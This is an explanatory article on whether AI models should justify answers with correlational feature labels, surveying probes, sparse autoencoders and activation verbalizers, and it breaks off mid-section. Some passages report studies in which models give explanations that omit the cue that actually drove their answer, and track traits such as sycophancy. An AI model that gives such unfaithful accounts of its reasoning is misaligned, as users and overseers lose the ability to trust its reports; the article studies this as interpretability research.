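# Should AI systems explain their outputs using correlational feature labels?

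## How feature labels reach a model and its users

A feature label is a short description, such as "financial risk" or "elderly user", that researchers attach to a pattern in the internal activity of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Feature labels began as a tool for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside these models. People use them to find where a model represents a topic, to trace faults and to change behaviour. Software can also show a label to the person chatting with the model, or add it to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes its reply. The model can then repeat the label to the user as the reason for its answer.

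A feature label normally shows that some pattern was present while the model processed a text, but the pattern is a reason for the answer only if it made a difference to the answer. A user who reads the label in a fluent sentence with "because" has no way to tell whether it did.

### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes at one token. A single entry is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, connect this to the hypothesis that models often need to represent more properties than an activation has entries. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or components in the activations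 that they treat as standing for one property each. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature by its geometry alone and leave open, until there is further evidence, whether it means anything to a person.

One way to find a feature is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, wanted to know whether Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, registers the age of its user. They generated 4,000 conversations in which a language model played users of known age, recorded the activations, and fitted a list of weights θ so that

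p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

comes out near 1 for, say, adults over 64 and near 0 for everyone else. Here x is the activation, 5,120 numbers long. The expression ⟨x, θ⟩ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of properties. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. McGrath (2024), in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, gives a common form:

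h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The first equation turns the activation x into a much longer list h, in which each entry is the strength of one feature; ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second equation uses h to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries in h, so the network learns to rebuild each activation from few active features. The features have no names at this point, so another language model reads passages on which a feature was active and describes what they have in common. That description, which is sometimes wrong, becomes the feature's label.

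### From an activation to a stated reason

The refinancing example is an invented case that shows how a label reaches a user. In it, the user asks an assistant whether to refinance a house.

1. The model processes the message, layer by layer, and advises against refinancing.
2. Monitoring software copies the activation at a chosen layer and token.
3. The software runs the activation through probes or a sparse autoencoder and keeps the features with the highest values.
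4. It looks up their labels and writes a line into the model's context: "financial risk 0.82, elderly user 0.61, formal tone 0.40".
5. The user asks why the assistant advised against the loan.
6. The model, with the conversation and the line of labels in its context, replies that it advised against the loan because it saw the user as elderly.

The meaning of the figure 0.61 depends on the tool. From a probe, it would be the classifier's estimate of the probability that the user is elderly. From a sparse autoencoder, it would measure how strongly the feature is active, on a scale that starts at zero and has no upper limit, so 0.61 might be weak for one feature and strong for another. Neither number measures how much the user's age contributed to the advice.

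It also matters where a probe reads the model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained the probes that read user attributes on an activation taken after their software added the sentence "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation. That activation comes from a computation about the user's age. The model answers the user's question without the added sentence, and it may then use the user's age less, or not at all.

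Keeping the strongest features is also a debatable choice. A related shortcut is to compare two versions of a model and pick the features whose activation differs most between them. OpenAI researchers caution that these features need not cause the behaviour under study, so they use attribution to select likely causes instead. McGrath also ranked features by attribution, using the model's gradients to estimate how much each feature raised the score of the token the model produced. On a screen, a list ranked by attribution can look identical to one ranked by strength.

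If the software inserts the labels before the model gives its advice, a label such as "elderly user" becomes part of the input and may itself influence the advice.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that a model asked to explain an earlier answer runs again over a text that now includes the answer, and that nothing guarantees this second run draws on whatever produced the first answer. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. In three models of between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their choice, three of the four models tested attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. These are small models, and the cue may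 still have influenced the explanations without being mentioned, but the results show that explanations can almost always omit a strong cause of an answer. A line of feature labels gives the model something to quote in its explanation, but does not connect the second run to the first.

### Three kinds of claim

The assistant would need more evidence for some kinds of "because" claim than for others. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests.

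An association claim is a claim that two things are statistically related. If an activation h at some layer helps predict whether the model refuses, so that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), an observer can decode refusal from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer causes the refusal. In the refinancing example, an association claim is that the "elderly user" feature tends to be active in conversations with older people, or in conversations that end with advice against borrowing.

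An intervention claim is about what happens when someone deliberately changes the activation. The experimenter removes a feature (ablation) or adds its direction (steering), then compares the outputs with those of the unmodified model. In Pearl's notation, p(refusal | do(h := h′)) is the probability of refusal after someone sets the activation to h′, rather than observing it at that value. For the loan, the claim would be that ablating "elderly user" across many refinancing conversations lowers the share in which the assistant advises against the loan.

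A counterfactual claim concerns whether, in a single case, the assistant would have given this user different advice in response to this message if the feature had been absent. An average over many conversations cannot settle that, because a feature may affect the advice in most of them but not in this one.

Evidence of an association does not establish what an intervention would do, and evidence of an average effect does not establish a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case. Readers would naturally take the assistant's sentence about the loan as a counterfactual claim. According to Joshi and colleagues, however, an automatically written label is supported only by an association: the description predicts which new texts will activate the feature, but nobody has tested what the feature does. They found a similar gap between claims and evidence in specialists'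 writing. Of the 186 claims they annotated from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported, which they attribute more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the output. *NeuroFaith* (2025) measures a similar property by extracting the concepts that a model's explanation mentions and checking whether each had an effect, inside the model, on the answer. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the statements are true, so that about 60 of every 100 statements made with 60 percent confidence are correct. A calibrated score can still accompany an unfaithful explanation. Suppose that 61 of every 100 users who score 0.61 on "elderly user" are elderly. The score is then calibrated as a statement about age, but the explanation "because I saw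 you as elderly" is unfaithful if age played no part in the advice.

### Which parts of the route exist

Interfaces that show labels to users have existed since at least 2024. Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard beside a chat window that displays the model's apparent estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. One of its age categories is "older adult", so the label in the refinancing example is plausible. Users can also pin an attribute, which steers the model. When the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, a chatbot that had earlier suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii said that no direct flights were available. This intervention provides stronger evidence than most labels have. The percentages, however, depend on probe accuracy, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording of the conversations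 alone predicts each attribute almost as well as the probes do.

TalkTuner shows its labels on a dashboard and keeps them out of the model's context. Chen and colleagues read the labels from the model's activations because they regarded a chatbot's own account of its reasoning as "convincing yet spurious." Putting the labels in the context would let the chatbot work them into that kind of account, which the dashboard was meant to bypass.

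In September 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire released a preview that let users chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inspect it with a sparse autoencoder. McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, says users could see which features had the highest attribution for a reply, with labels written by Claude, and turn those features up or down. Some features changed the output reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire deprecated its sparse-autoencoder demo and API in February 2026, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer.

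Newer displays describe the model more than the user. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a display that scores six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and updates the scores at every turn. A trait's direction v is the average activation of responses that express the trait minus the average activation of responses that express its opposite. The score is (a · v) / ‖v‖², where a is the activation at the last token of the user's message, so the display can change before the reply begins. In a trial with 246 participants, those who saw the scores anticipated and evaluated the chatbot's behaviour better than those who did not. Such a display helps people judge how a chatbot tends to behave, which is a more modest task than explaining why it gave a particular answer. Anthropic and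 the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offer a similar research demo for a single direction, the "Assistant Axis", which tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant character.

Another recent method does not use a fixed dictionary of labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes an activation in free text, and a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic, where the team works, explains that the second model is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the description can't be checked directly. The public demo, Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), lets visitors chat with an open model and read these descriptions, and one of its ready-made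 scenarios is titled "Explain Decisions".

Language models already receive feature data to interpret. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system in which an agent takes a feature from one of Google's Gemma-2 models and proposes a label. The agent then writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve matched ones that should not, and revises the label based on the results. For one feature, the original label omitted that the texts were in Spanish, and the agent narrowed it to Spanish verb forms expressing desire. However, the agent studies another model's features, and it has tools and time for experiments, which a chatbot given three labels in its context lacks.

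The experiments that come closest to giving a model feature labels for its own activations borrow from neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and try to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) fills a prompt with sentences, each followed by a label computed from the model's activation along a chosen direction. The model often learns to predict the label of a new sentence. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses labels with three levels, and also alters the model's internal state while leaving the text unchanged, to see whether the predictions change with it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tests whether models can control their activations, not whether they can report on them, and concludes that earlier positive results on control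 do not rule out superficial mechanisms. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead fine-tunes models on the results of interpretability experiments, so they get the information through training rather than in the prompt.

No published experiment appears to have given a chat model verbal labels for its own activations and then asked it why it answered as it did. The neurofeedback studies come closest, but their labels are mostly just 0 or 1, which contain nothing a model could build a story from. With a label like "elderly user" next to a question about a loan, a model could easily produce a story about age and debt.

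## How labels are produced and how accurate they are

The "elderly user" label in the refinancing example could come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or an activation verbalizer. Researchers check a probe's output against known facts about the texts, an autoencoder label against the texts on which the feature is active, and a verbalizer's description against the activation itself. A method can do well on its own check and still give a wrong label in a particular conversation, and none of these checks measures whether the feature affected the answer.

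### Probes

Each text i used to train a probe comes with an activation xᵢ and a training label yᵢ, which is 1 if the user is elderly and 0 if not. A fitting procedure searches for the weights θ that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], where pᵢ = σ(⟨xᵢ, θ⟩).

The sum grows fastest when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. Researchers usually score the probe by its accuracy on texts they kept out of training.

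A probe with high accuracy agrees with its training labels, but those labels may not capture quite what their name suggests. TalkTuner's age probes were trained on conversations in which a language model played the user. If the model wrote elderly users who mentioned grandchildren and pensions, a probe could reach high accuracy by responding to those topics. It would then label a thirty-year-old as elderly for asking about a parent's pension. Topic would be a confound, and more training conversations of the same kind would not remove it.

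A probe can also score well by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by learning them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Popular probes had low selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second but much less selective, so the two measures favour different layers. Selectivity does not detect confounds, however, and a probe that responds to talk of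 pensions could still be highly selective.

An accurate probe can also become inaccurate as its model is trained further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to models that were still in training, and the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations, and a correction fitted on pairs of old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy. A company that keeps training its model would need to update its probes, or users would see unreliable labels.

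### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI described a labelling procedure in which software marks the active tokens in each passage before a language model writes the label. For one feature, the marked phrases included "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a reader would guess that the feature responds to idioms. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

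Labels written only from the passages with the highest activations were too narrow. Sampling passages from the whole range of activations produced labels that also held for weaker activations, but weak activations still tended to be less related to the label. A display that shows every active feature would therefore be least reliable for the features that are only slightly active.

Researchers then test whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a language model reads the label and guesses the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. In detection scoring, the model only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. A standard version, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives it, is

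score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where M is the number of test passages, yₘ records whether the feature was active in passage m, ŷₘ is the model's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 when they match. A third method, fuzzing, marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether the marks fit the label.

EleutherAI give the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow. Their detection test used 50 passages that activated the feature and 20 random passages that did not. All 50 would contain "stop" and the 20 random ones probably would not, so the broad label could get all 70 right. It would wrongly predict that the feature is active on "bus stop", but random sampling hardly ever produces such a passage.

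The narrow label may be worse than the broad one for someone reading a display, which shows a label only when its feature is active. The text always contains "stop" when this feature is active, so the broad label is true but uninformative. The narrow label is false whenever the feature responds to "won't stop". Detection scores that tolerate broad labels therefore overstate how informative a label is to the reader, and labelling from the strongest passages makes false statements more likely.

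Broad labels also fail to tell features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the label. In one published set of annotations, 101 features share the label "plural nouns", which would divide its score by 101. The paper also proposes a stricter test, in which software finds the features most often active on the same texts as a given feature. The software then pairs one of the given feature's texts with a text from one of these similar features and asks a judge which fits the label better. With a label such as "plural nouns", the judge would do little better than chance if both features respond to plural nouns.

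The passages used to test labels can leak the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. In 91.3 percent of the passages with an active feature, the pipeline had cropped the text so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect markings). The language models that read the labels reached 0.838. The labels still carried some information. On passages that Chen rebuilt to remove the position cue, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled.

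Generation scoring is harder to pass with a vague label. A language model writes new texts to fit the label, and the researcher checks whether they activate the feature. When EleutherAI tried this, many labels produced sentences that did not activate their feature. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, improved on such labels by having the model describe its own feature directions. They insert a direction h into the model's prompt through a small adapter, f(h) = αh + b, and learn only the number α and the vector b from existing pairs of directions and labels. In a model with 70 billion parameters, 70 percent of the texts written from the new labels activated the right feature, compared with 50 percent for the labels used in training. The best adapter only tied with the existing labels on detection, at 0.722, in a test on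 an 8-billion-parameter model. About 85 percent of the improvement in validation loss, the error on labels kept out of training, came from b. Because b is the same for every feature, much of what the adapter learns is how a label should be worded.

### The same methods on untrained networks

Researchers can check how meaningful a label's score is by applying the labelling method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations and ran the usual labelling procedure. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those from the trained models.

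*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar demonstration for probes. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT (a 2018 language model) and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe then predicted better than chance whether a review was positive.

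A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so its activations retain a good deal of information about the text. A probe can detect "wonderful" or "terrible" in them even though the network hasn't learned what the words mean. The resulting label may well be true of the text and misleading only as a description of the model. In the refinancing example, "this conversation looks like one with an elderly user" could be correct even though there is no evidence that "the assistant saw you as elderly."

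Méloux and colleagues propose repeating each analysis on copies of the network with random weights and keeping only findings that clearly exceed the results from those copies. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call the test "a very low bar", and a label that fails it should not appear in an explanation of what a model did.

### Activation verbalizers

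A verbalizer is not limited to a list of properties or a fixed dictionary, which also makes its output harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their natural language autoencoder from two copies of the model they were studying.

1. Software takes an activation h from one layer, in their main tests about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. It inserts h into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place of one token.
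3. The verbalizer writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
4. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the chosen layer, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
5. Training rewards the verbalizer with −‖h − ĥ‖², so a smaller error earns a higher reward, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance recovered, which is

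1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A system that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Their autoencoders began at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after training.

The reward alone does not require readable English, and some early runs began producing garbled text even as the share of variance explained rose. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The summary prompt asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. So the verbalizer learned to imitate one model's guesses about another before any reconstruction training, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

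The descriptions contain real information, including about an author's age. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) collected blog posts by authors of known age and removed those that revealed the author's age. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to place each author in one of three age groups, once from the post and once from descriptions of its activations while reading the post. The model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the post for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

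Individual claims are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the released autoencoders for four open models. A language-model judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge that had only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. One source text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The standard for support is somewhat strict, because the judge counts any claim that the source neither states nor implies as unsupported, which could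 include a correct claim about the model's own processing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims as reconstruction improved during training, whereas Lek and colleagues saw the rate rise in all three models they retrained. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will remove the false claims.

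### Whether reconstruction tests a description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the test itself. Suppose a description links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half identifies the activation, and if the reconstructor needs nothing else, deleting the second half would not change the score. Replacing the second half with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed activation. A description can therefore identify the right activation and still misdescribe its role.

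*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) provides data on this argument from an experiment in the same month. Denamganaï used the reconstructor from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to score each description by how closely its reconstruction matched the true activation. Across 40 conversations, the verbalizer's description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then rewrote each description to change one claim, for example from "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance. The original scored higher than these altered versions only 60.2 percent of the time, and the 95 percent interval, from 47.1 to 72.8, includes chance.

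The vector reconstructed from the original description was already about 22 degrees from the true activation. Changing one claim in the description increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average, and substituting a description of a different conversation increased it by 23.86. Lightly rewording the original without changing its meaning added 1.78 degrees, so rewording raised the error more than making one claim false did.

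However, the experiment is weakened by Denamganaï's assumption that the verbalizer's own description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder lacked support in the source text. Where the original claim was already false, the rival claim only replaced one falsehood with another, so we would expect a result near chance. The experiment also tests only one autoencoder, and it covers claims about the conversation but not about the model's processing.

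Dingeto avoids the assumption by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, true or not. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, again using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 2 percent of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because when an activation did encode a topic, the test detected it only 28 percent of the time. Reconstruction still worked when the text was paraphrased but failed when Dingeto masked the content words. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations far less well than the general topic, which suggests that the verbalizer often invents details because the activation does not contain them.

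Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warn that a verbalizer may infer things the activation does not encode, because it is a full language model, and that nobody can trace a sentence back to a part of the activation. They advise people to read descriptions for themes, treat them as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. When they deleted claims one by one, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify a single claim. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing false claims close to the topic also did more harm than removing unrelated ones, which is expected if the reconstructor responds to similar wording rather than truth. The deleted claims also all concerned the input text.

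The team's case studies are better evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. In another case, the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to match the edit about half the time. In a third case, the user asked for odd numbers, but the prompt offered a reward for even ones. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions of this prompt, the model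 gave more odd numbers, although the edit mentioned no new answer.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such steering shows a causal connection, but they point out that the evidence comes from the steering and not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that steering identifies the state. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" could alter either a belief about rewards or a representation of the instructions, and the output would shift in the same direction. Their objection applies less to the Russian case, where the team found the cause in the training data. However, each of these successes supports a description that someone followed up. A description shown to a user during a chat has had no such check, and the follow-ups provide little evidence of how often it would be right.

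### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. Their example is an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is no closer on average than it was without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the added information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor remove it. If a noisy activation could be either "right" or "up", the description "horizontal" excludes "up" and makes the activation easier to restore.

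The table compares Flow-NLA with autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained in the standard way. The accuracy columns show the share of questions a judge answered correctly about the source text, such as its topic or tense, using only the description.

| Model | False or unsupported claims, standard (percent) | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA (percent) | Accuracy, standard (percent) | Accuracy, Flow-NLA (percent) |
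|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

The descriptions keep almost all the useful information, but most of their claims still lack support. The new reward is still based on the activation and does not involve checking claims against the text.

Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer normally, then continued for 50 steps in which a language-model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Claims became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The only clear loss was that the verbalizer detected artificially inserted concepts less often. Applying the same kind of supervision from the start had made its descriptions vague. For an announcement by a Korean language programme at Cornell, the unsupervised version invented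 a student club at Berkeley and another at Loyola Chicago, while the version supervised throughout described an event with "Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting". A low rate of false claims therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has improved, because its claims may only have become less specific.

Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during the model's training and minimises

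L_LM + w · L_heads,

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, L_heads is the classifiers' error on chosen content and w sets its weight. The model thus learns to keep that content easy to read from its activations. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, a new probe could then distinguish the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, against 0.82 without RECAP. (An AUC of 0.96 means that a randomly chosen true claim outscores a randomly chosen false one 96 percent of the time.) The verbalizer itself stated the chosen content correctly in only 44 to 46 percent of cases. RECAP therefore gives people a way to catch false claims more than a way to prevent them, and its designers must decide in advance which content to protect, a restriction that verbalizers were meant to avoid.

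More training on the usual reward does not reliably help either. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every ability improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer and when a book was written. One test asked whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which is close to what a user wants to know when an explanation says "because". Neither longer training nor any of the changes to the method improved scores on this test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

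## Why an accurate label need not name a cause

Even if the "elderly user" label is correct and the person asking about refinancing is 74, the assistant might have given the same advice without that feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that an observer can decode from an activation and information that the model's later computations use. A correct label is evidence only of the first. The model may not use the feature. The feature and the advice may both result from something else in the conversation, or the feature may merely tend to occur with another feature that does affect the advice.

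### Features that the model does not use

One way to test whether a model uses some information is to delete that information and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing*, deleting information from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer.

1. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
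2. They removed the direction that the probe relied on. For a direction w of length 1, this replaces each activation h with h − (w · h)w.
3. They trained a new probe on what remained and removed its direction too, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. They passed the remaining activation to the word-prediction layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

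Removing directions from an activation damages it no matter what they encode, so the team also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for four of the six properties, in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
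| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT clearly relied on parts of speech to predict words. Probes could also detect where phrases start and end, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removing a property affected word prediction.

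BERT could see the word it had to predict in this test, which explains the high starting accuracy. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So the same information can matter a little for one task and not at all for another. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. If so, a label taken from a late layer could describe information that BERT had already used.

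Sparse autoencoders also find many features that respond to the input but have no obvious effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives features in two Gemma-2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the words that a feature's direction would promote if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among those words. The output score measures how probable those words become when the feature is turned up on a neutral prompt.

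Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Moderate steering did not produce text about the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 but still made the model write about hair. About 60 percent of features had an output score below 0.01. But a low output score doesn't prove that a feature has no effect on the output. An "elderly user" feature could change financial advice through later features without making the word "elderly" more likely.

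### A shared cause

A feature can predict an answer well because something earlier in the model caused both the feature's activation and the answer. In the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. In the refinancing example, the user might mention living on a fixed pension. An early feature for "fixed income" could activate "elderly user" and, by a separate route, lead the model to advise against borrowing. "Elderly user" would then be active in most conversations that end with this advice, even though removing it would not change the advice.

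An experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, found no evidence that a set of features with plausible labels caused the behavior they were correlated with. The experimenter added a concept's direction to the model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Eleven sparse-autoencoder features were more active when the model detected the concept than when it missed it. Their labels referred to self-monitoring, emotional language and hedging, which all seem relevant to detection. Yet the model detected the concept in 75 percent of trials with all eleven features ablated, compared with 70 percent before. Activating the features without an added concept did not make false reports more common. The features may have become active because the model had already detected something. However, with only 80 trials per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

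### A stand-in for another feature

A probe for one concept often also picks up others that occur with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. It happens because, when several probes are equally accurate, common training methods favour the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

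Suppose one entry of an activation encodes age, another encodes money worries, and the examples hardest to classify are at (1, 1) for elderly users and (−1, −1) for everyone else. A probe that uses only the age entry puts each of these points 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights both entries equally puts them √2, or about 1.41, units away, so training leads to this probe. Its "elderly user" score will then rise when a young person worries about money.

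This is also a problem for amnesic probing. Removing the direction of such a probe also removes part of "money worries", and that could change the advice. When Kumar and colleagues applied the removal method to classifiers that did not use a concept at all, the classifiers either became less accurate or began to use the concept. Removing random directions as a control does not guard against this error, because random directions are not correlated with the task.

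Elazar and colleagues partly guarded against this by giving BERT the true value of the deleted property and retraining its last step. Word prediction recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations between words, so that removal had taken out other information too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring every removal on how completely it deletes the target property and how little it disturbs others. The phrase-boundary result is less open to the criticism that removal takes out too much, because that should have lowered accuracy, and accuracy did not fall.

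Sparse autoencoders have a related bias. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

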